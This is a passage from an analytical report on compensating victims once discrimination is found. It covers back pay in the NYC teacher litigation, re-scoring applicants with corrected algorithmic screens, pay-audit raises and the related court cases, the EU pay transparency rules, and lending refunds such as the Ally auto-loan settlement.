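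The board appealed the first 347 judgments, and the Second Circuit upheld all of them in *Munoz v. Board of Education* (2021). Individual awards are the general rule, and the court found them practical here for several reasons. Even by the board's account, the vast majority of these people would have been hired, so they weren't competing for a few places as the Miami officers were. Evidence about how long someone would have taught could include their stated plans, their health, whether they were still working, and how long their relatives had kept their jobs. The board had also weakened its own case by arguing, when it was trying to stop the teachers from suing for damages as a group, that back pay was "highly individualized" and naming start and end dates as examples.

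The board's better argument was that the awards totaled more than its statistics on comparable teachers predicted. The Second Circuit answered that there was no evidence the statistics were more reliable than the individual findings, and that the first 347 awards might not be typical. It also approved applying the usual rule of resolving doubts against the employer.

That rule can raise the total award even if every individual decision is reasonable. Suppose 100 people each had an 80% chance of appointment. A court that gives each of them the benefit of the doubt will compensate all 100 for lost careers, when only about 80 would have been appointed. A group estimate is therefore a useful check on the total, although the court didn't require one.

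The case has cost the city hundreds of millions of dollars. Salary claims of all kinds cost the city $18 million in the 2021 fiscal year, before large-scale payments began. They reached $437.5 million in 2022, mainly because of this case, according to the NYC Comptroller's *New York City Comptroller’s Office Releases FY 2022 Claims Report*. The NYC Comptroller's *City Paid $1.45B in Settlements Last Fiscal Year* attributes another $218.8 million to the case in 2023. Salary claims then rose to $439.75 million in 2024, which the Comptroller again attributed to the teacher judgments. By then the city had dropped its appeals of hundreds of judgments, K-12 Dive reported.

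*At the Cost of $1.8 Billion* (2026) reports awards of about $1.8 billion to more than 5,200 teachers, or roughly $346,000 each. The average firefighter settlement award was about $67,400. One likely reason is that the firefighter claimants shared the value of a limited number of jobs, while nearly every teacher would have had a job of their own.

The court has also approved at least $10.2 million in interim legal fees and awarded two of the original plaintiffs $272,996 each for helping to bring the case. It was still handling individual claims in October 2026, almost 30 years after the teachers sued. One deceased teacher's estate needed an extension that June to make pension contributions.

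### What re-scoring adds

The invented employer can re-score past applications by running them through the corrected screen to see which results change. This gives it better evidence about individuals than Miami had, because Miami couldn't repeat the police chief's interviews under different rules.

Suppose the corrected screen would advance 260 of the 3,280 people from group B whom the old screen rejected, and reject 80 of the 720 whom the old screen advanced. The group's net gain would still be 180 places, as before, but the employer now has the names of 260 rejected applicants whom the corrected screen would advance.

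Each of the 260 applicants lost an interview that had about a one-in-five chance of leading to a job. One-fifth of a $40,000 loss is $8,000, so paying each person for that lost chance would cost $2.08 million. The table compares this with other ways of paying group B.

| Method | People paid | Each receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata division among everyone rejected | 3,280 | $439 | $1.44 million |
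| Re-scoring, total capped at the shortfall | 260 | $5,538 | $1.44 million |
| Re-scoring, each person's lost chance | 260 | $8,000 | $2.08 million |
| Re-scoring, full award to each person | 260 | $40,000 | $10.4 million |

Under pro rata division, 92% of the money would go to the 3,020 people whom the corrected screen would also have rejected. Re-scoring directs the money to people with a much better claim, but produces two possible totals.

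The $640,000 difference between those totals comes from the 80 people who did better under the old screen. At one hire for every five interviews, the 260 lost about 52 jobs and the 80 gained about 16, so the group's net loss is about 36 jobs. Capping the total at $1.44 million treats the jobs that went to the 80 as partial compensation for the jobs the 260 lost.

*Connecticut v. Teal* is a good reason not to do that. The Supreme Court held that promoting some Black employees didn't make up for unlawfully excluding others, and a job for one of the 80 likewise does little for someone among the 260. *Hameed* supports the opposite view, because the court capped what the union owed at the group's shortfall.

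A statistical argument also supports the smaller total. Any two screens will produce different results for some applicants, even if neither discriminates. The corrected screen would also advance 100 (2.4%) of the 4,200 group A applicants whom the old screen rejected. If this ordinary variation changed the same share of group B's rejections, it would account for about 78 of the 260, leaving 182, which is close to the net figure of 180.

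This suggests that the group lost about 36 jobs to discrimination, but it doesn't identify the 78. The estimate may also be too high, because the flaw that hurt group B could also have kept out some of the 100 people from group A. A court that resolves doubts against the employer would have reason to choose $8,000 each. An employer negotiating a settlement could reasonably begin at $5,538.

#### Why another good model would choose different people

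The 260 names depend on which corrected screen the employer uses, because an equally good one could advance different people (model multiplicity). Many applicants score close to the cutoff, and small changes in training can move them across it. Suppose a second screen also finds 260 people, but only 190 are on both lists. Each list would then have 70 people who aren't on the other, and those 140 people would receive $8,000 or nothing depending on which screen the employer happened to keep.

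The employer could reduce this arbitrariness by re-scoring everyone with, say, 100 models that meet the same standards for accuracy and disparity. It would then weight each payment by how many of them advance the person:

payment = share of models that advance the person × chance of being hired after an interview × value of the job

An applicant advanced by 95 of the 100 models would receive 0.95 × 0.20 × $40,000, or $7,600, and one advanced by only 10 would receive $800. If the models advance an average of 260 previously rejected people, the total is still $2.08 million, but more people share it and nobody's claim depends on a single model. The employer should choose the models before it sees any names or totals, since it could otherwise choose a set that reduces what it owes.

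The employer could also use re-scoring to try to rebut the presumption in *Franks* and *Teamsters*, by arguing that the 3,020 people whom the corrected screen would still reject lost nothing. A court might well reject this argument unless the employer validates the corrected screen. If the employer can't do that, the best estimate of the total is $2.30 million, and the 260 are only some of the people who may have a claim.

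Even a valid screen can't reproduce the managers' decisions. The one-in-five chance is an average, and some of the 260 would have impressed the managers more than others. The employer also needs the original applications in the form the old screen received them. If it has deleted them, its only options are equal shares or hearings.

### Whether applicants from group A have the same claim

The 100 people from group A whom only the corrected screen would advance lost the same thing as the 260, an interview with a one-in-five chance of a job. Suppose the old screen rejected people with gaps in their work history, even though the job doesn't require continuous employment. An applicant from group A and one from group B who each took two years off to care for a parent would have lost their chance for the same bad reason.

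Under Title VII, the 260 could bring a disparate-impact claim, but the 100 probably couldn't. The law prohibits screens that unjustifiably harm a protected group, but it doesn't require screens to be accurate, and this one favored group A. A court also can't order back pay for someone an employer rejected for a reason other than discrimination.

An employer acting voluntarily has good reason to include them anyway. If the wrong lies in using a barrier the job doesn't justify, the two applicants with gaps in their work history were wronged in much the same way. Including group A also reduces the legal risk, since the employer wouldn't be choosing people by group. Paying the 100 at the same rate would add $800,000. Inviting all 360 people to new interviews would cost far less.

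The Dutch government faced a similar question when it corrected a biased fraud check. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and the agency that paid it, DUO, used a risk profile to decide whose living arrangements to investigate. The profile gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. Although it didn't include ethnicity, DUO investigated students with a migration background disproportionately often as a result.

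In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students whom DUO had penalized between 2012 and 2023, an average of about €6,000 each. Refunds didn't depend on a student's background or on proof that the student had followed the rules. The government reasoned that DUO had unlawfully selected students for investigation and so couldn't rely on the findings.

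This avoided thousands of disputes over who had suffered discrimination, but the government also repaid some students who had claimed money they weren't entitled to. It could make the repayments fairly easily because it had a record of every fine and grant it had taken back. The invented employer has no such list of losses, and reversing all 7,480 of its rejections would make no sense.

### Offering jobs and retroactive seniority

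A court can divide money into shares, but it can't divide a job. It can order an employer to give victims priority for future openings, as the court in the firefighter case did for up to 293 claimants. But if 260 people have a claim to 36 or 52 jobs, someone still has to choose which of them to hire.

The simplest method for the invented employer is to give people the interviews they lost. Managers could interview the 260, or all 360, as vacancies arise. If they hired one in five of the 260, as before, 52 would get jobs. These hiring decisions would also be better evidence of who had lost a job earlier. The employer could then give the 52 full back pay and the rest nothing, which would again cost $2.08 million.

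This has some drawbacks. People may have gained or lost skills since they first applied, and those who have found better work may not come back even though they lost income in the meantime. Managers might also reject more people if each hire required a $40,000 payment. Paying everyone for the lost chance and holding the interviews separately would remove that incentive, though some people would then receive more than they lost.

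Someone who joins years late because of discrimination may also need retroactive seniority, which gives them the start date they would otherwise have had. In *Franks*, a driver's seniority affected vacations and pensions, which mainly cost the company money. It also determined who could choose the best routes and who would be laid off first, where one driver could gain only if another lost.

Suppose an employer unlawfully rejected an applicant in 2020, then hires her in 2026 with seniority dating from 2020. If the employer lays people off by seniority, a colleague who has worked there since 2022 will lose his or her job before she does. The colleague did nothing wrong, but without the 2020 date the applicant would rank below everyone hired during the six years she missed, and the discrimination would continue to affect her for the rest of her career.

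The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Franks* that courts should ordinarily award victims seniority from the date they applied. The company had argued that this would hurt its other drivers. The Court replied that such conflicts would always arise, so refusing seniority for that reason would defeat the purpose of compensating victims. It described the result as sharing the burden. Nobody lost a job, and drivers hired in the victims' place kept the seniority they had earned, so most victims would still rank lower than they would have without the discrimination. Justice Powell objected that the decision harmed "perfectly innocent employees".

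*Teamsters* left trial judges to balance these interests after identifying the victims. A judge might have to decide, for example, whether a victim or a laid-off driver should get the next vacancy. Seniority can be harder to award in a settlement than after a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of Hialeah* describes a proposed agreement under which a Florida city would offer jobs to 18 of 30 former applicants, with retroactive seniority for all purposes, and divide $450,000 among those eligible. The police and firefighters' unions objected. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to approve the part that would have let the new hires outrank current employees, because the unions hadn't agreed to it and no trial had established a violation.

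The invented employer could avoid much of this conflict by awarding seniority for pay, vacation and pensions but not for layoffs or choice of shifts. It would then bear almost all the cost, but the new hires would remain more exposed to layoffs than they should be. A court that followed *Franks* would normally want a good reason for that.

#### Restoring time on the kidney waiting list

US hospitals have made a similar correction for people waiting for a kidney transplant. Time on the list strongly affects who gets the next kidney, much as seniority affects who gets the next promotion. Adults usually start to build up waiting time when they begin dialysis or when an estimate of their kidney function falls to 20 or below. For years, the common formulas raised that estimate for Black patients by about 16% or 21%. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment could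 get about 21 or 22 instead, and not start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the national transplant list, banned race-based formulas for kidney function in 2022. It gave hospitals a year from January 2023 to find the Black patients on their lists whom the old formulas had delayed. If medical records showed that a formula without race would have given a patient a score of 20 or below at an earlier date, the hospital moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to that date. By March 2024, hospitals had corrected the records of more than 14,000 patients, crediting them with about two more years of waiting time on average.

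Re-scoring worked especially well here. The adjustment had applied only to Black patients, so there was no equivalent of the 100 applicants from group A. Each person's new date came from a blood test and a fixed threshold, so nobody had to guess how an interview would have gone. Other patients kept all their waiting time but could move down the list, like the drivers in *Franks*. The rules were stricter about missing evidence. Under *Teamsters*, the employer had to prove that a rejected applicant hadn't been a victim, but a kidney patient with no early test results on file couldn't show the delay and got no time back.

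## Adjusting salaries after a pay audit

In some ways pay is easier to correct than hiring. The people affected are usually still on the payroll, and an employer can raise someone's salary without taking a job from anyone else. But a pay audit, like a hiring audit, measures a difference between group averages, so the employer still has to decide whose salary to change and by how much.

### Predicting salaries

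Most pay audits use regression. The auditor's software works out how much each job-related factor, such as the type of job, experience or qualifications, adds to pay across the workforce. It also includes a term for sex or race:

salary = base amount + effects of job-related factors + effect of sex + individual difference

The effect of sex, or the unexplained gap, is the average difference in pay between men and women who are alike on every other factor in the model. The individual difference is how far one person's salary is above or below what the model predicts.

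An employee's predicted salary depends on whose pay sets the standard. The University of California Academic Senate describes a method that bases the standard on white men's pay, given their education and experience, then measures how far each person's salary departs from it. If the standard included everyone, underpaid women's salaries would lower it, especially in jobs held mostly by women.

Suppose the invented employer audits the pay of 100 current employees in two jobs. The men's average in each job is the predicted salary.

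| | Women | Men | Women's average pay | Men's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 40 | 10 | $48,000 | $50,000 |
| Engineering | 10 | 40 | $76,800 | $80,000 |

Across both jobs, men average $74,000 and women $53,760, a difference of $20,240. If the women earned as much as men in the same jobs, they would average $56,000. The mix of jobs therefore accounts for $18,000 of the difference. The other $2,240 is the unexplained gap, which is 4% of $56,000. (If the employer had steered women into support jobs, controlling for the job would hide that.)

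Pay also varies within each job. Suppose half the men earn 6% more than predicted and half earn 6% less, while half the women earn 2% more and half earn 10% less. With this much variation among 100 people, the estimated 4% gap has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. It is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so it is statistically significant.

### Three ways to give raises

The employer could give every woman the same percentage raise, give a raise to everyone who earns less than predicted, or look for the cheapest set of raises that makes the gap statistically insignificant. The percentages below are shares of predicted salary.

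| Method | Who gets a raise | Yearly cost | Gap afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal raise of 4% for women | 50 women | $112,000 | None |
| Raise everyone below prediction | 25 women, 25 men | $251,000 | 2% |
| Cheapest raises | 10 women, all engineers | $16,000 | 3%, not significant |

The equal raise makes most sense if the cause of the gap lowered every woman's pay by about the same proportion. A woman who now earns 2% more than predicted would have earned 6% more than predicted without the gap, so she has lost as much as the other women. The equal raise works badly if the gap came from a few managers or from low starting salaries, because some of the money would go to women who lost nothing. The employer would also have to justify choosing who gets the raise by sex.

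Raising everyone who earns less than the model predicts to their predicted salary applies one rule to both sexes, so it carries less legal risk. But it costs the most and removes only half the gap. Among employees already paid more than predicted, men still earn 6% more than predicted and women only 2% more. The remaining gap is more statistically significant than the original, at about 3.6 standard errors, because the raises removed much of the variation in pay. The rule also gives raises to people who earn less than predicted for good reasons that the model doesn't include, such as weak performance.

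### Why the cheapest raises may miss the most underpaid

In *On a Firm's Optimal Response to Pressure for Gender Pay Equity*, Anderson, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues (2019) used formal analysis and one employer's pay data to work out how a profit-maximizing firm would distribute raises to shrink its measured gender pay gap at the lowest cost. Bjarnadóttir also developed an algorithm that companies could use for this purpose, and the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where she teaches, reported that the team had a provisional patent.

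The aim is to find the raises that reduce the measured gap most per dollar. People in low-paying jobs are good candidates because a given percentage raise costs less. Women whose job-related characteristics resemble those of men at the firm are also good candidates.

The example shows why it matters how closely women resemble men. A regression compares women with men in the same job and weights each job by the number of women times the number of men, divided by the job's total staff. Support has 40 women and 10 men, so its weight is 40 × 10 ÷ 50 = 8. Engineering has 10 women and 40 men, so its weight is also 8. Each job therefore determines half of the estimate, although engineering has only 10 of the 50 women.

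Giving the ten female engineers a 2% raise costs $16,000. It cuts the gap in engineering from 4% to 2% and the overall estimate from 4% to 3%, which is just under two standard errors. Reducing the overall estimate by the same amount through raises in support would cost $40,000, even though support workers earn less. To bring the overall estimate to zero, the employer could give the female engineers raises of 8% each, for $64,000. They would then earn 4% more than male engineers, while the 40 women in support would still earn 4% less than the men in support.

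The calculation doesn't depend on whether the person receiving a raise was underpaid. The employer could give 4% raises to the five female engineers who already earn more than predicted and nothing to the five who earn 10% less than predicted. The cost and the measured gap would be the same. The gap would even be slightly less statistically significant, because pay would be more spread out.

Anderson and colleagues also found that some men may get raises and that raising certain women's pay would widen the measured gap. Suppose men have more experience than women. Raising the pay of the most experienced men makes experience look more valuable, so the model attributes more of men's higher pay to experience and less to sex. A raise for a woman with very little experience can make experience look less valuable, so the model attributes more of the difference to sex.

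A firm might also shrink its measured gap without giving any raises. Anderson and colleagues identify when a firm could "explain away" a gap by adding a factor such as job category to the audit, and when this would backfire. In the example, adding job category reduces the gap from 27% of men's average pay to 4%. Adding qualifications could increase the gap if the women were better qualified than men on the same pay.

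The cheapest raises are therefore an effective way to pass an audit, but they compensate underpaid employees poorly. Calculating the gap separately for each job would reveal this strategy, because support workers would still have a 4% gap. An employer could also compare each raise with how far the recipient's salary had been below the predicted amount.

### Raises that male professors challenged

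In three US cases, men sued universities that had raised women's salaries after a regression found a pay gap. The appeals courts all applied the *Weber* and *Johnson* test for voluntary plans that favor a group, but none approved a particular amount.

At Virginia Commonwealth University, male faculty earned an average of $10,827 more than female faculty. After controlling for factors such as rank, tenure, doctorates and experience, a university committee found a gap of $1,354 in 1989 and $1,982 in 1991. The university set aside more than $440,000 for women's raises, and all 172 women who applied received one. The Fourth Circuit's *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996) identified three things the regression had left out:

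- **Performance.** The university had previously based raises on teaching, research and service, but the committee thought these were too hard to measure consistently.
- **Past administrative posts.** Professors who had served as administrators kept their higher salaries when they returned to teaching, and 71 of the 82 in the study were men.
- **Time spent teaching.** The study counted the years since someone began teaching and didn't subtract career breaks.

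The university argued that rank and tenure partly reflected performance, and that there was no reason to think women were less productive on average. Judge Luttig replied that this assumed what the study was supposed to determine. He added that the women might have outperformed the men, in which case the study had understated the gap. The dissenters objected that the men's expert had never run a regression to show that the missing factors would change the result.

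Nine of the 14 judges rejected the lower court's ruling for the university and sent the case back for trial. Judge Wilkins explained that the size of the gap mattered as well as its existence, because the university had calculated its fund by multiplying the average gap by the number of women in the study and adding benefits. If factors missing from the study explained half the gap, the fund was twice as large as it should have been.

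In 1989 the University of Minnesota settled a group of pay claims by agreeing to $3 million in raises for women, beginning with 3% for every woman on the academic staff. The women's statistician had found a pay gap of between 4.1% and 10.3%, using models that left out rank and market pay because they might themselves reflect discrimination. The university's statistician included them and found a gap of 2%, which wasn't statistically significant. The two sides compromised on a model that showed a 6% gap, though neither it nor the earlier models included a measure of performance.

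Ian Maitland, a male professor, sued the University of Minnesota over raises it gave female faculty under a 1989 settlement. In *Maitland v. University of Minnesota* (1998), the Eighth Circuit held that a pay gap of 6% or 10% might justify the raises but one of 2% probably wouldn't, so a trial had to decide which estimate to believe. A judge had approved the settlement, but that made little difference because the judge had never found that a gap existed. Maitland's case eventually settled too, according to the Center for Individual Rights, which represented him.

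#### The Northern Arizona raises

A dispute over raises at Northern Arizona University led to a ruling on when such raises are too large. In 1993 the university's president, Eugene Hughes, spent $207,613 on raises for women and minority men who earned less than the predicted salary of a similar white man. The regression used to predict salaries included rank, experience, discipline and tenure, but not performance or whether someone had a doctorate. Under this model, 85 women and minority men earned less than predicted, as did 192 white men, but the white men received no raises.

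In *Rudebusch v. Hughes* (2002), the Ninth Circuit accepted under Title VII that a university could exclude white men from raises meant to correct a pay gap. They hadn't lost a chance at the money, because the university had found it only for that correction. However, the raises could do no more than "attain a balance", and the court doubted that they met this limit, because the predicted salary was an average and many white men also earned less than it. The court was stricter about the race-based raises under the Constitution, partly because the evidence of a racial gap was so weak, but it held that Hughes wasn't personally liable.

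In the example of 100 employees, raising the salaries of only the 25 women who earn less than predicted would overcorrect the pay gap. The raises would cost $140,000. None of the women would then earn less than predicted, and half would still earn 2% more than predicted. Women would go from earning 4% less than comparable men to earning 1% more.

The Ninth Circuit sent this question back, and in 2004 the trial judge ruled that the 1993 raises had gone too far. The university had tried to repair the damage in 1994, when Hughes's successor spent about $693,000 on further raises, including at least $1,240 for each of the men who sued. In *Rudebusch v. Arizona* (D. Ariz. 2006), the judge held that this wasn't enough. The 1994 raises were based on comparisons within departments, while the 1993 raises were based on comparisons across the whole university.

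The judge based the men's back pay on the salaries predicted by the original regression, although both sides agreed it was flawed. The university objected that this would pay the men about $1,200 more than if they had been women. The example supports that objection, because raising the lower-paid men as well turns the women's 1% lead into a 2% gap. The judge answered that the court's task was to compensate the men who had sued, not to repair the university's plan. Forty professors received $1.4 million in back pay and raises, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *White, Male Professors in Arizona Win Judgment* (2006).

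A safer method is to use the regression to decide whose pay to examine, then review each person individually. The Ninth Circuit noted that Arizona State University had let any faculty member who earned less than predicted file a claim. The University of Arizona's *Report on 2022 Salary Equity Evaluation and Outcomes for Career Track Faculty* describes a similar approach. The university found no systematic gap by sex or race, but after comparing people with their closest peers, it made $666,217 in adjustments, about 0.9% of the salaries it reviewed. Individual reviews take more work than a formula and may leave part of a group gap in place, but they let the employer consider performance and explain each raise.

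### The ban on cutting wages

The Equal Pay Act of 1963 bars US employers from correcting an illegal pay gap between men and women by reducing anyone's wage rate. The Act requires equal pay for men and women who do substantially equal work in the same establishment, unless the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or another factor other than sex. In the example, the employer therefore can't close the gap by reducing every man's pay by 4%, which would save it $148,000 a year.

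The Supreme Court applied the Equal Pay Act in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974). Corning had paid male night inspectors more than female day inspectors. It later opened the night jobs to women and set a common rate for new employees, but let the existing night inspectors keep their higher pay. The Court held that the company had to raise the day inspectors' pay to the night rate.

The act allows a gap to close through slower growth in men's pay. Since 2018, UK employers with at least 250 workers have had to publish figures on their gender pay gaps. Duchini, Simion and colleagues (2020) found that this requirement closed 18% of the gap by slowing men's wage growth. In 2006, Denmark began requiring firms to produce pay statistics by sex. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues found in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* that the gap fell by about two percentage points, or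 13%, again mainly because men's pay rose more slowly.

Slowing pay growth for everyone in an overpaid job is a gradual form of leveling down, and a US employer could do it without breaking the Equal Pay Act. Freezing men's pay because they are men would still be disparate treatment under Title VII.

### The EU's 5% rule

The EU Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 sets a size at which employers must act on a pay gap. It applies to each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. The process has four steps:

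1. The employer reports its gender pay gaps. Those with at least 150 workers must first report by June 7, 2027, and those with 100 to 149 by June 7, 2031. Employers with 250 or more then report every year, and smaller ones every three years.
2. If the average pay of women and men in any category differs by at least 5%, the employer must justify the difference with objective, gender-neutral criteria.
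3. If it can't, it has six months from the report to correct the gap.
4. If the gap remains, the employer and workers' representatives carry out a joint pay assessment. They look for the causes and agree on measures, and the employer must remove the unjustified differences within a reasonable time.

Alam describes a 2018 Portuguese law that required employers with more than 250 workers to justify a pay gap above 5% or plan how to eliminate it.

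The 4% gaps in the example wouldn't trigger a joint assessment, but an underpaid woman could still bring an equal-pay claim. Workers can also ask for pay information, which the employer must normally provide within two months. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), employers must tell applicants the starting pay or range early enough for them to negotiate, and must not ask about their past pay.

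Checking each job category separately makes the strategy of giving the cheapest raises less useful. If the pay gap were 6% in both jobs, spending the whole budget on engineers would still leave the gap among support staff above the 5% limit. But an employer could cut both gaps to 4.9% and stop, or define the categories so that fewer of them reach 5%.

EU countries had until June 7, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* reported that 22 of the 27 hadn't fully done so. By November 20, the position was as follows, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026):

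- **In force:** Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia and, since November 19, Spain. Some duties start later, and Lithuania's first reports aren't due until March 2028.
- **Adopted but not yet in force:** Finland, where the government has proposed a start date of January 1, 2027.
- **Partly in force:** Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia and Poland. Austria's and Belgium's rules cover only parts of the public sector.
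- **Bills before parliament:** These include France, Denmark and the Netherlands. France's bill would allow fines of up to 1% of payroll, or 2% for a repeat offense.
- **No published bill:** These include Germany, Hungary and Ireland. Sweden has a complete draft, but its government doesn't intend to introduce it and wants the EU to reopen the directive.

National rules also differ in ways that affect the correction. Bulgaria's bill, for example, would give employers one year to remove an unjustified pay difference. As of September 18, the European Commission had taken no legal action against the countries that missed the deadline, according to Teraz.sk's *ETUC chce, aby eurokomisia trestala EÚ za netransparentné odmeňovanie* (2026).

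## Repaying borrowers and reconsidering loans

A lender can discriminate by charging some borrowers too much, by wrongly turning people down, or by never seeking business in certain neighborhoods. These harms need different corrections. Overcharges are the simplest to repay because the loan file records what each borrower paid. But outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race, so a lender that finds a racial disparity may not know which borrowers to compensate.

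### Overcharges, denials and neglected areas

Two federal laws deal directly with discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans tied to housing. In 1994 ten federal agencies explained how they would enforce both laws in the *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (Federal Register, 1994). They told any lender that discovers discrimination to find out how far it extends and what caused it, and then to take these steps:

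- identify customers whose applications it may have mishandled, offer credit to those it wrongly denied, compensate them for their losses and tell them their legal rights
- correct the policies that contributed to the problem
- train or discipline the employees involved
- consider outreach, different marketing or new loan products for the groups it has served badly
- improve its audits so that the discrimination doesn't recur

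If a lender overcharged a borrower, the agencies could require it to refund the money and change the loan's terms. Suppose a borrower takes out a five-year, $20,000 car loan at 5.29% when similar borrowers pay 5%. The monthly payment is $380.09 instead of $377.42, which adds up to about $160 over the life of the loan. If the lender discovers the overcharge after two years, it owes the borrower $64 for the payments already made and should cut the rate to 5%. It should also take about $34 off the balance, because the borrower has repaid less of the debt than they would have at 5%.

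Wrongful denials can cost people much more. The agencies counted the extra cost of a replacement loan as part of the loss. If a lender wrongly denies someone the same loan at 6% and they borrow elsewhere at 9%, they pay about $1,711 more in total. Someone who couldn't borrow at all may have lost a house or a way to get to work, and those losses are harder to price.

The lender also has to reconsider the application. Re-scoring the original application shows whether the lender should have approved it, but the applicant's finances may have changed since then. The lender can reasonably use the original application to decide who gets compensation and current information to decide how much each applicant can safely borrow.

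A lender that has avoided an area may have few applications from there to reconsider. The 1994 statement lists other remedies the Justice Department might seek, such as opening branches, advertising in minority-oriented media and extending the bank's service area. Settlements have also included subsidized loans. In 2023, City National Bank agreed to put at least $29.5 million into a loan subsidy fund for majority-Black and Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles County. Such a fund helps people who want to borrow there now, but they may not be the people the bank neglected.

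The 1994 statement never had the force of law, and no agency appears to have formally withdrawn it. *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (FDIC, 2024), part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, still drew on it. But the agencies no longer accept its position that lenders can break ECOA through disparate impact. The FDIC told banks in 2025 that it would look only for disparate treatment, according to Reg Report's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025). The corrective steps still make sense for disparate treatment, and for disparate impact where another law prohibits it.

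### The self-test privilege

In 1994 the agencies encouraged lenders to test themselves for discrimination but warned that the results generally wouldn't be confidential. If a test found a problem, the results could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit against the lender. Congress responded in 1996 by making the results of some self-tests privileged, so regulators and applicants can't obtain them for use under ECOA or the Fair Housing Act. The lender gets this protection only if it takes appropriate corrective action on any likely violation.

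According to BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, a lender must act once the results show that a violation is "more likely than not", even if nobody has proved it in court. The lender must address both the cause and the effects, which could mean changing a policy and compensating the applicants whom the test identifies as probable victims.

The Federal Reserve (1997), which wrote the original rule for ECOA, limited the privilege to tests that create information the lender can't get from its loan files. These include sending in fictitious applicants and surveying real applicants about how the lender treated them, but not reviewing existing loan files, even with statistical analysis.

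Most AI audits of lending would therefore fall outside the privilege, because regressions on past loans and re-scorings of old applications analyze files the lender already has. Running a model on pairs of invented applications that differ only in signs of race or sex looks more like using fictitious applicants and has a better claim to protection. Even then, the privilege wouldn't cover the loan files or the fact that the lender ran a test.

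A lender can also lose the privilege by using the results to defend itself or by disclosing them voluntarily, so publicizing a favorable self-test could expose the details. The privilege covers only voluntary tests, and it may not protect a lender sued solely under state law.

### The Ally auto-loan settlement

The best-known example of refunds based on estimated race involves Ally, which bought car loans from dealers. Ally set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on credit risk. It let dealers add a markup and paid them from it, so they had a reason to charge as much as a customer would accept.

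In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department alleged that this policy had a disparate impact. They estimated that markups averaged about 0.29 percentage points more for Black borrowers than for similar non-Hispanic white borrowers, 0.22 points more for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers, and 0.20 points more for Hispanic borrowers. Ally settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay $98 million, according to Goodwin's *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013). Of that, $80 million was for borrowers and the rest was a penalty.

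#### Estimating race from names and addresses

Ally's loan files didn't record race, so the CFPB estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG uses census data to find what share of people with the borrower's surname belong to each racial or ethnic group, then adjusts those shares for where the borrower lives.

If half the people with a borrower's surname belong to a group, the odds that the borrower belongs to it are 1 to 1. If members are three times as likely as other people to live in the borrower's neighborhood, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. This assumes that, among both members and nonmembers, people with that surname are as likely as others to live in the neighborhood.

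#### Who was overcharged

An average gap between groups doesn't show how much any individual was overcharged. One way to estimate that is to compare each borrower's markup with the average for similar white borrowers. If that average is 1 percentage point, a borrower whose dealer added 1.8 points was overcharged by 0.8 points, and one whose dealer added 0.8 points wasn't overcharged.

As with the invented employer's re-scored applicants, paying only the people who lost out can cost more than the group's net loss. If five Black borrowers paid markups of 1.8 points and five paid 0.8, against a benchmark of 1 point, the first five overpaid by 4 points in total and the other five underpaid by 1. The group's net loss is 3 points, but repaying the five who overpaid would take 4.

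Ally's settlement administrator wrote to potentially eligible borrowers in 2015, asking them to confirm that they qualified. The CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages* lists three conditions: the borrower received an Ally loan between April 2011 and December 2013, at least one person on the loan was Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, and the loan cost too much.

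About 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers received payments on roughly 235,000 loans, an average of about $340 per loan before interest. The order also required Ally to keep compensating people who were overcharged, which gave the company a financial reason to fix its markup policy. Ally later paid another $38.9 million under this requirement for loans made in 2014.

#### What critics found

Critics attacked both the estimates of race and the comparison of markups. In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade group, the consulting firm Charles River Associates concluded that errors in the estimates and ordinary differences between car markets largely explained the gap in markups. Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee called the CFPB's work "junk science" in the title of a 2015 report. In 2018 Congress overturned the bureau's guidance on dealer markups, though this didn't undo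 the Ally settlement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) renewed the criticism in August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* describes BISG as one of several "dodgy" methods. The FTC objects that investigators infer a disparity from names and addresses, then infer discrimination from that disparity.

Errors in estimated race can make a gap look either larger or smaller. Random errors usually shrink it, because they mix members of both groups. But if dealers charge more in neighborhoods with little competition, and the method estimates race from neighborhood, a price difference between neighborhoods can look like a difference between races. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) notes that methods of this kind had been seen to exaggerate disparities in practice, and explains when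 each kind of error occurs.

The criticism of BISG is a good reason to check its results against loans where race is known, such as mortgages. It doesn't rule out that the borrowers Ally paid were overcharged, because the administrator also asked them to confirm their eligibility.

### Paying borrowers whose race is uncertain

Suppose a lender has 10,000 borrowers and estimates the probability that each belongs to an overcharged group. The estimate is 0.9 for 1,000 borrowers, 0.5 for 2,000 and 0.1 for 7,000. If these probabilities are accurate, about 2,600 borrowers belong to the group (900 + 1,000 + 700). If each of them overpaid by $200 and nobody else overpaid, the total loss is about $520,000.

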